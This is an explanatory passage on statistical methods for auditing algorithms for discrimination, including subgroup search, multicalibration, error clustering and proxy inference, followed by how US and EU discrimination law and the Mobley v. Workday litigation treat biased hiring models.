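Bommasani and colleagues found the disparities at pymetrics because they knew which groups to compare. An auditor who does not know this must search through many more. Suppose a company records ten yes/no attributes of each applicant, such as being over 40 or having a disability. A subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible subgroups, counting the whole population as one. An eleventh attribute would triple the number. Many subgroups are also tiny, since specifying all ten attributes divides 10,000 applicants into 1,024 subgroups with fewer than ten members on average.

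### Fairness gerrymandering

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss an extreme disparity. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a model that selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. With 100 people of each kind, the selections look like this:

| | Men | Women | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
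| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can accept people at equal rates by race and by sex while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It can happen unintentionally, and they found milder cases in models trained on real data with standard methods.

An auditor cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because the people a model misjudges are themselves a group with a 100 per cent error rate. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define from recorded protected characteristics. They measure the disparity for each group as

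group's share of the population × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|

For Black women in the table, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The model fails if the result for any group exceeds a limit set in advance. Multiplying by the group's size stops chance gaps in tiny groups from dominating the audit, but it also hides severe harm to small groups. If the model never selected anyone from a group making up 1 per cent of the population, the result would be 0.005, the same as for a two-point gap in a group making up 25 per cent.

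Checking every group separately would take too long, so the method turns the search into a prediction problem:

1. The auditor collects each person's protected characteristics and the model's decision about them.
2. The auditor trains a second model to predict the decision from those characteristics alone.
3. If the second model does better than guessing the more common decision for everyone, its rule points to a group with a disparity.

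In the table, guessing "selected" for everyone is right half the time. The rule "rejected if a Black woman, otherwise selected" is right 75 per cent of the time, which exposes the disparity. An auditor can use the same procedure to check false-positive rates by including only people whose true outcome is negative.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is about as hard as a well-known learning problem for which no method is both fast and always successful. Ordinary regression often works in practice, and they used it to audit data on crime in US communities with 18 protected attributes. But an audit may find nothing only because the second model was a poor predictor.

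According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for reducing bias often equalise results for each characteristic but leave substantial gaps between combinations of characteristics. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested such methods on US census survey data. When a method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point, results for combinations of race and sex got worse in 69.9 per cent of cases. The methods may account for only part of this, because the figure was already 55.0 per cent when Tomar compared ordinary models that differed only in their random seed.

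### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for a group as a whole and still be unfair to some of its members. Suppose 100 people from one community apply for loans. Forty of them have always paid their rent on time, and 80 per cent of these would repay, compared with 30 per cent of the other 60. If a lender gives everyone a score of 0.5, the scores are calibrated for the community, because 50 of the 100 would repay. But if the lender approves only people who score at least 0.6, it rejects all 40 reliable tenants.

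Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a stricter standard called multicalibration. The developer chooses a large collection of groups, which may overlap. For every group and every score v, the average outcome among members with that score must be close to v:

|v − average outcome among group members who score v| ≤ α

Here α is a small tolerance. The algorithm starts with any set of scores and searches for a group and score that break the rule. It moves those people's scores towards their average outcome and repeats the search until it finds no more violations. If the lender's collection includes both the community and its reliable tenants, the algorithm raises the 40 tenants' scores to about 0.8. The 60 people still at 0.5 now break the rule, so it lowers their scores to about 0.3.

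Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process ends after a limited number of steps and loses almost no accuracy. Developers can define the groups using any recorded feature, so they could protect an algorithmic group, such as people with a certain phone and email provider, without deciding whether the law recognises it.

The amount of data the algorithm needs rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so squaring the number of groups doubles the requirement. Greater precision requires far more data. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' formula, halving the tolerance multiplies the required sample by about 45.

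Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and it cannot correct a biased label. A multicalibrated prediction of medical costs would still understate the needs of patients who have trouble getting care. Multicalibration also offers little protection if the features are too limited to distinguish the qualified members of a group. Without rent records, the lender could not identify the 40 reliable tenants.

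### Clusters of errors

Images have no columns for an auditor to combine, so researchers look for clusters of similar images that a model gets wrong. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs rely on the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment. These models miss patients who have not been treated yet, which is dangerous. Hospitals may not record which X-rays show a drain.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding such groups. The method needs a trained model and a set of correctly labeled images.

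1. A separate network turns every image into a list of numbers, placing images and written descriptions with similar meanings close together.
2. A clustering algorithm groups images that are similar in content and also in the model's predictions and errors.
3. The method finds the phrases closest to each cluster and offers them as descriptions.

To test Domino, the researchers created 1,235 settings, each with a group that they already knew a model handled badly. Domino found 36 per cent of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed almost two thirds.

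People can also misread the clusters. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed clusters of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model failed. The researchers then checked each description against a larger sample of matching images and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those images.

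| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Clusters from Domino | 73% |
| Clusters from another method, PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Randomly chosen errors | 35% |

Only Domino did significantly better than randomly chosen errors. Clusters that were easy to describe were no more likely to reveal a real weakness. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, it was correct 60 per cent of the time, about the same as for all clusters. The three students who saw each cluster all agreed on what it showed in only a quarter of cases.

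Clusters mislead because the methods that find them select for errors. Suppose a model misses 20 of 200 photographs of skis at dusk, which is no worse than its usual error rate. A cluster containing those 20 would suggest that it always fails on such photographs. An auditor has to find the other 180 before drawing a conclusion. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for this step, which tries to collect every example that fits a description.

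### Associations without correct answers

An image search has no correct ranking for the query "good person", so there are no errors to cluster. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, instead compare the top results with the whole collection. One AI model writes a caption for every image, and another extracts the things it mentions, such as "smiling" or "tie". The method then calculates, for each of these,

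share of top results that mention it − share of all images that mention it

Testers can look for disparities without listing the groups in advance. When the researchers used the model AIMV2 to search a collection of faces for "person", Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common in the top results than in the whole collection, and smiling people were 12.3 points more common. Across the models they tested, 14 of 15 such associations went in the same direction in a second collection of faces.

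The captioning model may be biased too. Parent and colleagues show that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the captioner's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If the captions mention a smile in 70 per cent of pictures that contain one and 10 per cent of pictures that don't, the measured gap is 60 per cent of the true one and has the same direction. But this proof assumes that the captioner is equally reliable for top results and other images. If it detects smiles more often in sharp photographs, and the search model ranks sharp photographs higher, the method could report an association with smiling that does not exist. The method also cannot find anything that the captions never mention.

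### False alarms

An auditor who tests all 59,049 subgroups at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about 2,950 false alarms, even if the model treats every group alike. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests prevents most of these, but it lowers the required p-value to less than one in a million. Only a very large gap, or a gap in a very large group, could meet that standard.

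*KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, combines a less strict correction, like the one Bommasani and colleagues used, with a permutation test. The computer shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and records how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. This works for a modest list of comparisons chosen in advance. But with 5,000 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002, far too large to meet the threshold set by the strict correction for 59,049 tests.

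Splitting the data helps when the list of groups is long. The auditor searches one half for suspicious groups, then tests only those groups on the other half. If the search produces 20 candidates, the tests should raise at most one false alarm on average. But splitting also halves the number of people in each group.

Small groups remain a problem whichever correction is used. In a group of 50 with a true selection rate of 50 per cent, chance alone can move the observed rate by 14 points in either direction. *KAISEN* marks groups below a minimum size as untested and reports the smallest difference detectable in the data. This is more informative than reporting a pass, which a reader could mistake for evidence of equal treatment.

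### Predicting race better than success

In January 2026, Coston proposed a test for auditors who suspect that a model has learned to predict a characteristic instead of its intended outcome. The test requires the model's scores, one or more acceptable outcomes, and an impermissible outcome such as race.

1. For each outcome, the auditor recalibrates the scores, converting them into probabilities of that outcome.
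2. The auditor calculates how far each person's probability was from what actually happened.
3. A statistical test compares these losses. The model passes if it predicts the acceptable outcomes significantly better than the impermissible one. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Coston applied the test to a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would earn above-median first-year grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7 per cent of students, but did not pass for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91 per cent.

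The race result is weaker evidence than it seems. The data divide students into white and non-white, and 93 per cent are white. Giving every student a 93 per cent chance of being white, with no other information about race, would produce an average loss of about 0.25 on the logarithmic scale that Coston used. Giving every student a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades would produce a loss of 0.69. Recalibration does not remove this difference, so the model was almost certain to fail however little its scores revealed about race. Another version, trained to hide race, also failed, although its scores correlated only 0.10 with race.

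AUROC is more useful here because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. The original model's AUROC was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50 for gender. Its scores therefore separated students by race much better than by the outcome it was trained to predict, and they separated students by gender no better than chance.

Coston also tested COMPAS scores and could not establish that they predicted re-arrest better than they predicted being under 25. The scores narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Passing would not have shown that re-arrest is a fair record of crime. The test also examines only the characteristics someone chooses to check, so it cannot identify others that no one suspected.

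### Turning a hidden pattern into words

A model can sometimes detect a pattern that nobody has named, and people can then work out what it is. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, did this with judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. They trained a network to predict the decisions from defendants' mug shots alone. The pixels accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. An earlier version, *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, reports that the photographs remained highly predictive after controlling for race, skin colour and other demographics.

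To find out what the network was using, the researchers generated artificial faces and gradually altered them so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. They showed these faces to people and asked what had changed. Over 30 per cent of participants pointed to how well groomed the face was, according to Bocconi University. A second feature was how heavy the face looked. Both features correlated with the judges' real decisions, even after accounting for demographics and facial features that psychologists had already studied.

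The network here was a tool for studying human judges, but an auditor could use the same procedure on a hiring or lending model by altering inputs until its score changed. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that the procedure would also work for other complex data, such as phone records and satellite images. The results would still need checking, because an altered face may change in several ways at once, and participants may name the most obvious change rather than the one that affected the score. A correlation between grooming and the judges' decisions also does not prove that grooming influenced them.

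The procedure also requires that people be able to see the pattern. It might fail on the X-rays that reveal race, because radiologists comparing two versions of an image might notice no difference.

### Missing and inferred characteristics

Many organisations record race or disability for only some people, or not at all. Tomar hid demographic labels from methods for reducing bias, and the audit then recommended a different method in 37.3 per cent of comparisons. But rerunning the audit with all the labels and a new random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8 per cent. Without the second figure, a reader would blame the missing labels for changes that also happen when no labels are missing.

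This does not mean that missing labels are harmless, because Tomar measured disparities with the complete labels, which a real auditor would not have, and each new seed also changed the sample of people. The study is more convincing as a warning about single runs. After a repair that set a separate cutoff for each group, the worst-off combination of race and sex changed in 73.4 per cent of the problem cases. But it also changed in 58.4 per cent between ordinary runs, so an auditor who names the worst-off group after one run may name another after the next.

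When auditors lack data on race, they often infer it from names and addresses, and insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are considering allowing this. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested the practice on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The usual method labelled 65 per cent of Black voters correctly and mislabelled 32 per cent of them as white.

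Such errors normally make the gap between groups look smaller because they mix the groups together. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are really white, those white people are counted in the Black average. To measure this effect, Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. The table shows how much higher each group's average monthly premium was than that of white voters.

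| Group | Stated race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

Mixing alone would have reduced the gap for Black voters by about a third, but using inferred race increased it by more than a quarter. The errors depended on where people live, because the method uses ZIP codes and tends to assign people to the most common group in their area. A Black voter in a mostly white area is more likely to be labelled white, so the people labelled Black tend to live in areas where premiums may be higher.

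This example probably exaggerates the problem, because the premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and gender, and ZIP code also determined the inferred race. Still, it shows that an auditor cannot assume inferred race always understates a disparity. Xin and colleagues suggest letting a trusted third party hold the data on people's stated race and run the comparison, so that the insurer never sees that data.

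### Borderline results and computer arithmetic

Two computers running the same model on the same data can produce different outputs for the same person because they round numbers differently. *Same Model, Different People*, published in November 2026, tested whether this changes the results of fairness audits.

A small language model made the same 204,204 decisions on three different processors when it used standard 32-bit arithmetic. A faster setting that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and only slightly more than half of the people affected on one were also affected on the other. None of these changes altered a pass-or-fail result in the main tests.

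Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had larger effects. One compressed language model selected 54 per cent of people instead of 45 per cent, and its gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.67 to 4.17 percentage points. The compressed model therefore passed a test with a 5-point limit, which the original had failed. When the researchers adjusted it to select as many people as the original, it failed too. It had passed because it selected more people, and there was no sign that it was fairer.

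No setting changed the result of a test based on the 0.8 impact ratio. In the main analysis, results switched between pass and fail only when the gap was already so close to the limit that sampling error could have put it on either side. Auditors should record which hardware and settings they used, but reporting a margin of error would prevent more mistakes.

### Attributes nobody recorded

Suppose a hiring system uses computer games, and 5 per cent of applicants have a slight hand tremor. The system rejects 80 per cent of applicants with a tremor and 50 per cent of everyone else, so the overall rejection rate is 51.5 per cent. If tremors are equally common in every recorded group, each group's rate will also be 51.5 per cent, and an audit of all 59,049 subgroups will find no disparity. Auditing more applicants would not help, because no combination of the recorded attributes separates people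 with tremors from the rest.

Multicalibration or error clustering might do better, because a tremor could leave traces in the game data. But both require data on how well applicants would have done the job, and the employer never learns this about the people it rejects. If the label only records whether someone plays like current staff, rejecting people with tremors may not count as an error. Even if a cluster appeared, someone would still have to realise that an unusual pattern of clicks came from a tremor.

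The employer is more likely to find the problem by asking rejected applicants whether anything made the games hard to play, or by having people with a range of disabilities try the games before it starts using the system.

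## How discrimination law treats learned patterns and chosen goals

An applicant rejected by a hiring game because of a hand tremor may have a legal claim even if nobody meant to exclude people with tremors. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic and usually requires proof of intent, from disparate impact, which does not. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, deals with disparate impact in three steps:

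1. The applicant identifies an employment practice and shows that it harms a protected group more than others.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, though neither requires intent. A firm can seldom justify direct discrimination, but it can justify indirect discrimination if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Dutch institute found indirect discrimination in Meta's job ads.

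The boundary between direct and indirect discrimination matters when a model infers a protected characteristic from other data. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against insurers' use of sex to set prices. Xenidis and Senden (2020), in *EU non-discrimination law in the era of artificial intelligence*, warn that a model could instead use tastes in sports or cars that are more common among men. Prices might barely change, but the insurer could then argue that the discrimination was indirect and try to justify it.

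### Intent and the Workday case

In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that foreseeing harm to a group is not enough to show intent, because the decision-maker must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm, not merely "in spite of" it. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, calls such tests "essentially useless" for algorithms, because a statistical process has no intent. The people who build and use the algorithm do have intent, so an employer who deliberately picks a proxy to exclude Black applicants is still liable. But if an audit reveals an unexpected disparity and the employer keeps the model because it predicts well, the employer's knowledge of the disparity does not by itself prove intent.

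The leading US case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in February 2023. According to Midpage's case summary, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination in July 2024 because he had alleged no facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate, and awareness of a discriminatory effect was not enough. That ruling is narrower than Swisher's account, which says the claim failed because an algorithm has no intent.

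In January 2024 Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit, partly because it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory", as Law and the Workplace (2024) reported. For the disparate-impact claim, Mobley's own rejections could not show that a particular practice caused a broad disparity. He filed a new version, and in July Lin let the disparate-impact claim proceed because the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation that Workday had used biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. Lin also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that had delegated their screening to it.

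### Naming the practice responsible

When a model combines a hundred weak signals, there may be no single feature that a claimant can blame for a disparity. Title VII partly solves this problem by letting a claimant challenge a decision process as a whole if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. In May 2025 Lin took a similar approach to the age claims, treating Workday's recommendation system as one unified policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. She gave preliminary approval for a collective action, and more than 15,000 other applicants over 40 have opted in.

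Workday now argues that there is no single system to challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to break up the age collective and reject a September request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The case concerns three features, one of which compares résumés with job postings. Workday says that two companies built them using different training data, that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them, and that customers' recruiters decide whom to reject.

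Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the age collective. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday supplied did not include it. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that did not. This comparison is weak evidence for Workday, since most applications to any employer end that way. A better test would compare the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants with and without the features, but that would require the missing age data.

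A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do, and told HR Dive that they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if that is true, the tools could still use proxies for those traits. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software can infer poor health from medical leave and patterns in a work history that suggest treatment and recovery. In June 2026 Lin allowed that claim to continue.

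### Whether the law accepts the employer's goal

A disparity caused by a badly chosen target variable raises a different problem, at the second step. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that an employer can usually justify a practice by showing that it predicts how people will do at work, and machine learning is designed to find such predictors. A court should first ask whether the target variable is related to the job. If it is, the employer only has to show that the model predicts it well.

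When a company gives men the richest territories, its sales figures understate women's ability. A model trained on those figures learns to favour men partly for that reason. The company still has a good defence if the model predicts sales accurately, because sales are plainly related to a salesperson's job.

The defence would be harder if the label only recorded whether someone resembled current staff, as it did at pymetrics. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs suing Workday allege that its tools learn from information about employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this. If the allegation proved true, Workday would need separate evidence that resembling the workforce predicts good performance.

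The duty to consider less discriminatory alternatives provides another way to challenge a model's target. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical estate agency whose model predicts sales in an employee's first year and selects few women. Experts find that a model trained on sales over the first two years would have no disparate impact and would barely change the firm's total sales. The agency would then struggle to defend its choice of first-year sales.

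Whether the two-year model counts as an adequate alternative depends largely on how broadly a court defines the employer's needs. If the agency needs high first-year sales, the two-year model is worse by definition. If it needs good salespeople, both targets measure that imperfectly, and the agency has to explain why it prefers the one that excludes more women. Obermeyer and colleagues compared models that differed only in their label, and a claimant could offer similar evidence. But the claimant must normally find the alternative, which requires enough data to train and compare models.

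European courts could examine a model's target when they ask whether a practice is necessary. Xenidis and Senden describe a promotion model that is not given applicants' sex but scores performance partly by average working hours, which disadvantages women because they do more of the caregiving. An employer might have to explain why it measured hours rather than the work people completed in them.

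### Swisher's limit on mutual information

Swisher wants to spare claimants from having to identify a guilty feature. The proposed test measures how much a model's output reveals about a protected characteristic, using a quantity called mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here X is the characteristic, Y is the model's output, and the sum covers every combination of the two. The result is 0 bits if race and the output are unrelated. With two equal-sized groups and a yes-or-no output, it reaches 1 bit when race can be determined exactly from the output.

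In Swisher's example, a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. White applicants who are recommended make up 0.4 of the total, as do Black applicants who are not, and the other two combinations make up 0.1 each. If race and the output were unrelated, each share would be 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.278 bits

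Swisher suggests a limit such as 0.1 bits, or 10 per cent of the maximum. A model above the limit would be presumed discriminatory. Its user would have to show that they had a compelling interest in exceeding the limit and that no less discriminatory design would suffice.

The main objection is that legitimate predictors also carry information about race. The table applies the formula to other selection rates, again with two equal-sized groups.

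| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.278 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| 5% | 0% | 0 | 0.025 |

The second row could describe a perfect model. If 60 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B are qualified, a model that selects exactly the qualified people exceeds the limit. Its user could try to rebut the presumption by showing a "compelling interest", but that is a stricter standard than business necessity. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula uses only selection rates and group sizes, so a proxy for race and a sound measure of skill get the same result if they produce the same selection rates.

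The limit can also be far too lenient. In the last row, an employer hires one in twenty applicants from group A and none from group B. Because almost everyone is rejected, a rejection gives little information about an applicant's group, and the model passes easily. The impact ratio would expose this disparity. Regulators could set a lower limit for jobs that few applicants get, but they would lose the single threshold that makes Swisher's proposal simple.

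### Fagan's comparison of proxy power

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, tries to separate proxies from legitimate predictors by comparing models. Suppose a bank predicts loan defaults from two facts, whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. Each accounts for half of the variation in the risk of default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both lose all their predictive power, so they were only proxies for divorce. (Prince and Schwarcz reasoned in the same way about the Facebook group and genetic risk.)

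An algorithm's total proxy power reflects how much its features act as stand-ins for a protected trait such as marital status. If two models predict equally well, Fagan would require the bank to use the one with less proxy power. This addresses the main objection to Swisher's test, because a feature that predicts default independently of marital status still predicts it when the statistician adds marital status to the model.

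But a better model with no proxies may not exist. In Fagan's example, that model uses military service, which predicts default perfectly and is unrelated to marital status, but Fagan admits such a discovery is unlikely. In the earlier loan example, the trait shared by 80 per cent of group A was the only useful feature, so removing it would make the predictions worse. For such cases, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power and accept small losses of accuracy. Someone would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

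Fagan would leave the search for the better model to claimants, because a defendant has little reason to look hard for evidence against itself. This works only if claimants can get the data for testing. In May 2026 the court in *Mobley* refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. It accepted that the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, which made the testing material confidential. The plaintiffs may still be able to get the underlying data. But Swisher points out that the ruling gives companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, and some law firms already advise this.

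### Regulating how developers build models

Kleinberg and colleagues would require developers to keep the training data, objective and resulting model, and make them available for examination. Reading the code will not show why a model produces a disparity, but experts can change one feature of an application to see whether the score changes, or retrain the model with a different objective. Neither experiment is possible with a manager who claims to have chosen the "best worker", so Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove.

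This proposal deals with both routes to disparity better than the other two. Swisher and Fagan measure a model's relationship to a protected characteristic, while a record of the objective also lets a court question what the model was built to predict. The proposal would even allow some uses of race. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students, a model given applicants' race can learn to correct for the bias, much as Stucchio's regression did.

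The proposal suits models trained for one task better than chatbots, which have no recorded standard for "best candidate" to examine. An employer could still keep its prompts and the chatbot's answers, and experts could rerun the prompts with different names. Records may also be split among several companies, as they would be if Workday's account of its three features is right.

### Rules in December 2026

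US federal agencies have largely turned away from disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, including those under Title VII (Chang, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission cited its guidance on hiring algorithms when it supported Mobley, but later deleted that guidance. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed to drop its disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts.

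An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. They may have to do so without help from an agency that can demand a company's records before a lawsuit. Whether job applicants can bring such claims under the federal age discrimination law is less settled. Two federal appeals courts have held that they cannot. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

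Plaintiffs can also sue under state law. In June 2026 Lin allowed the plaintiffs to sue under California's employment law even though some live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable.

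Some states and cities have also passed rules about automated decisions. An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and can fine violators up to $1,500 a day, but a state audit in December 2025 found problems with the city's enforcement.

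The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many hiring and credit-scoring tools, to assess them before putting them on the market. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of the duties for these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring and credit tools until December 2027 at the latest. The original date applies unless the European Parliament and the member states approved the change. Existing law on direct and indirect discrimination applies either way.

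### The case for and against disparate-impact liability

Without disparate-impact claims, US federal law would do little about disparities that no one intended. An employer could buy a model, avoid asking how it treats different groups, and truthfully deny any intent to discriminate. Disparate-impact liability gives the employer a reason to check and to look for a better model. Such searches have sometimes reduced disparities with almost no loss of accuracy.

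The executive order argues that this liability treats any difference in outcomes as presumed discrimination and pushes businesses to balance their decisions by race. The first charge overstates the law, because an employer can defend a practice that is related to the job. But a defence is expensive, so a cautious employer might balance its decisions by race to avoid being sued. Employers can also face claims over differences they did not create. Kleinberg and colleagues note that applicants from poorly funded schools may have weaker applications on average, and that changing the screening rule will not improve the schools.

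Liability may also discourage testing, since a bad result is evidence against the company. Companies can avoid that risk by using lawyers to keep their tests confidential, but then applicants and regulators learn nothing from the results. A law that requires testing and disclosure, like New York City's, prevents companies from skipping tests or withholding results, provided the authorities enforce it.

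The charge of racial balancing is most serious when a developer uses race to build a model that selects groups at more equal rates. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions. Swisher argues that a limit on mutual information is different because it constrains a system's design and gives nobody an advantage because of race, though a court might disagree. In Lipton and colleagues' hiring simulation, some qualified women lost their places under a parity constraint that applied only to the design, which makes the distinction harder to maintain.
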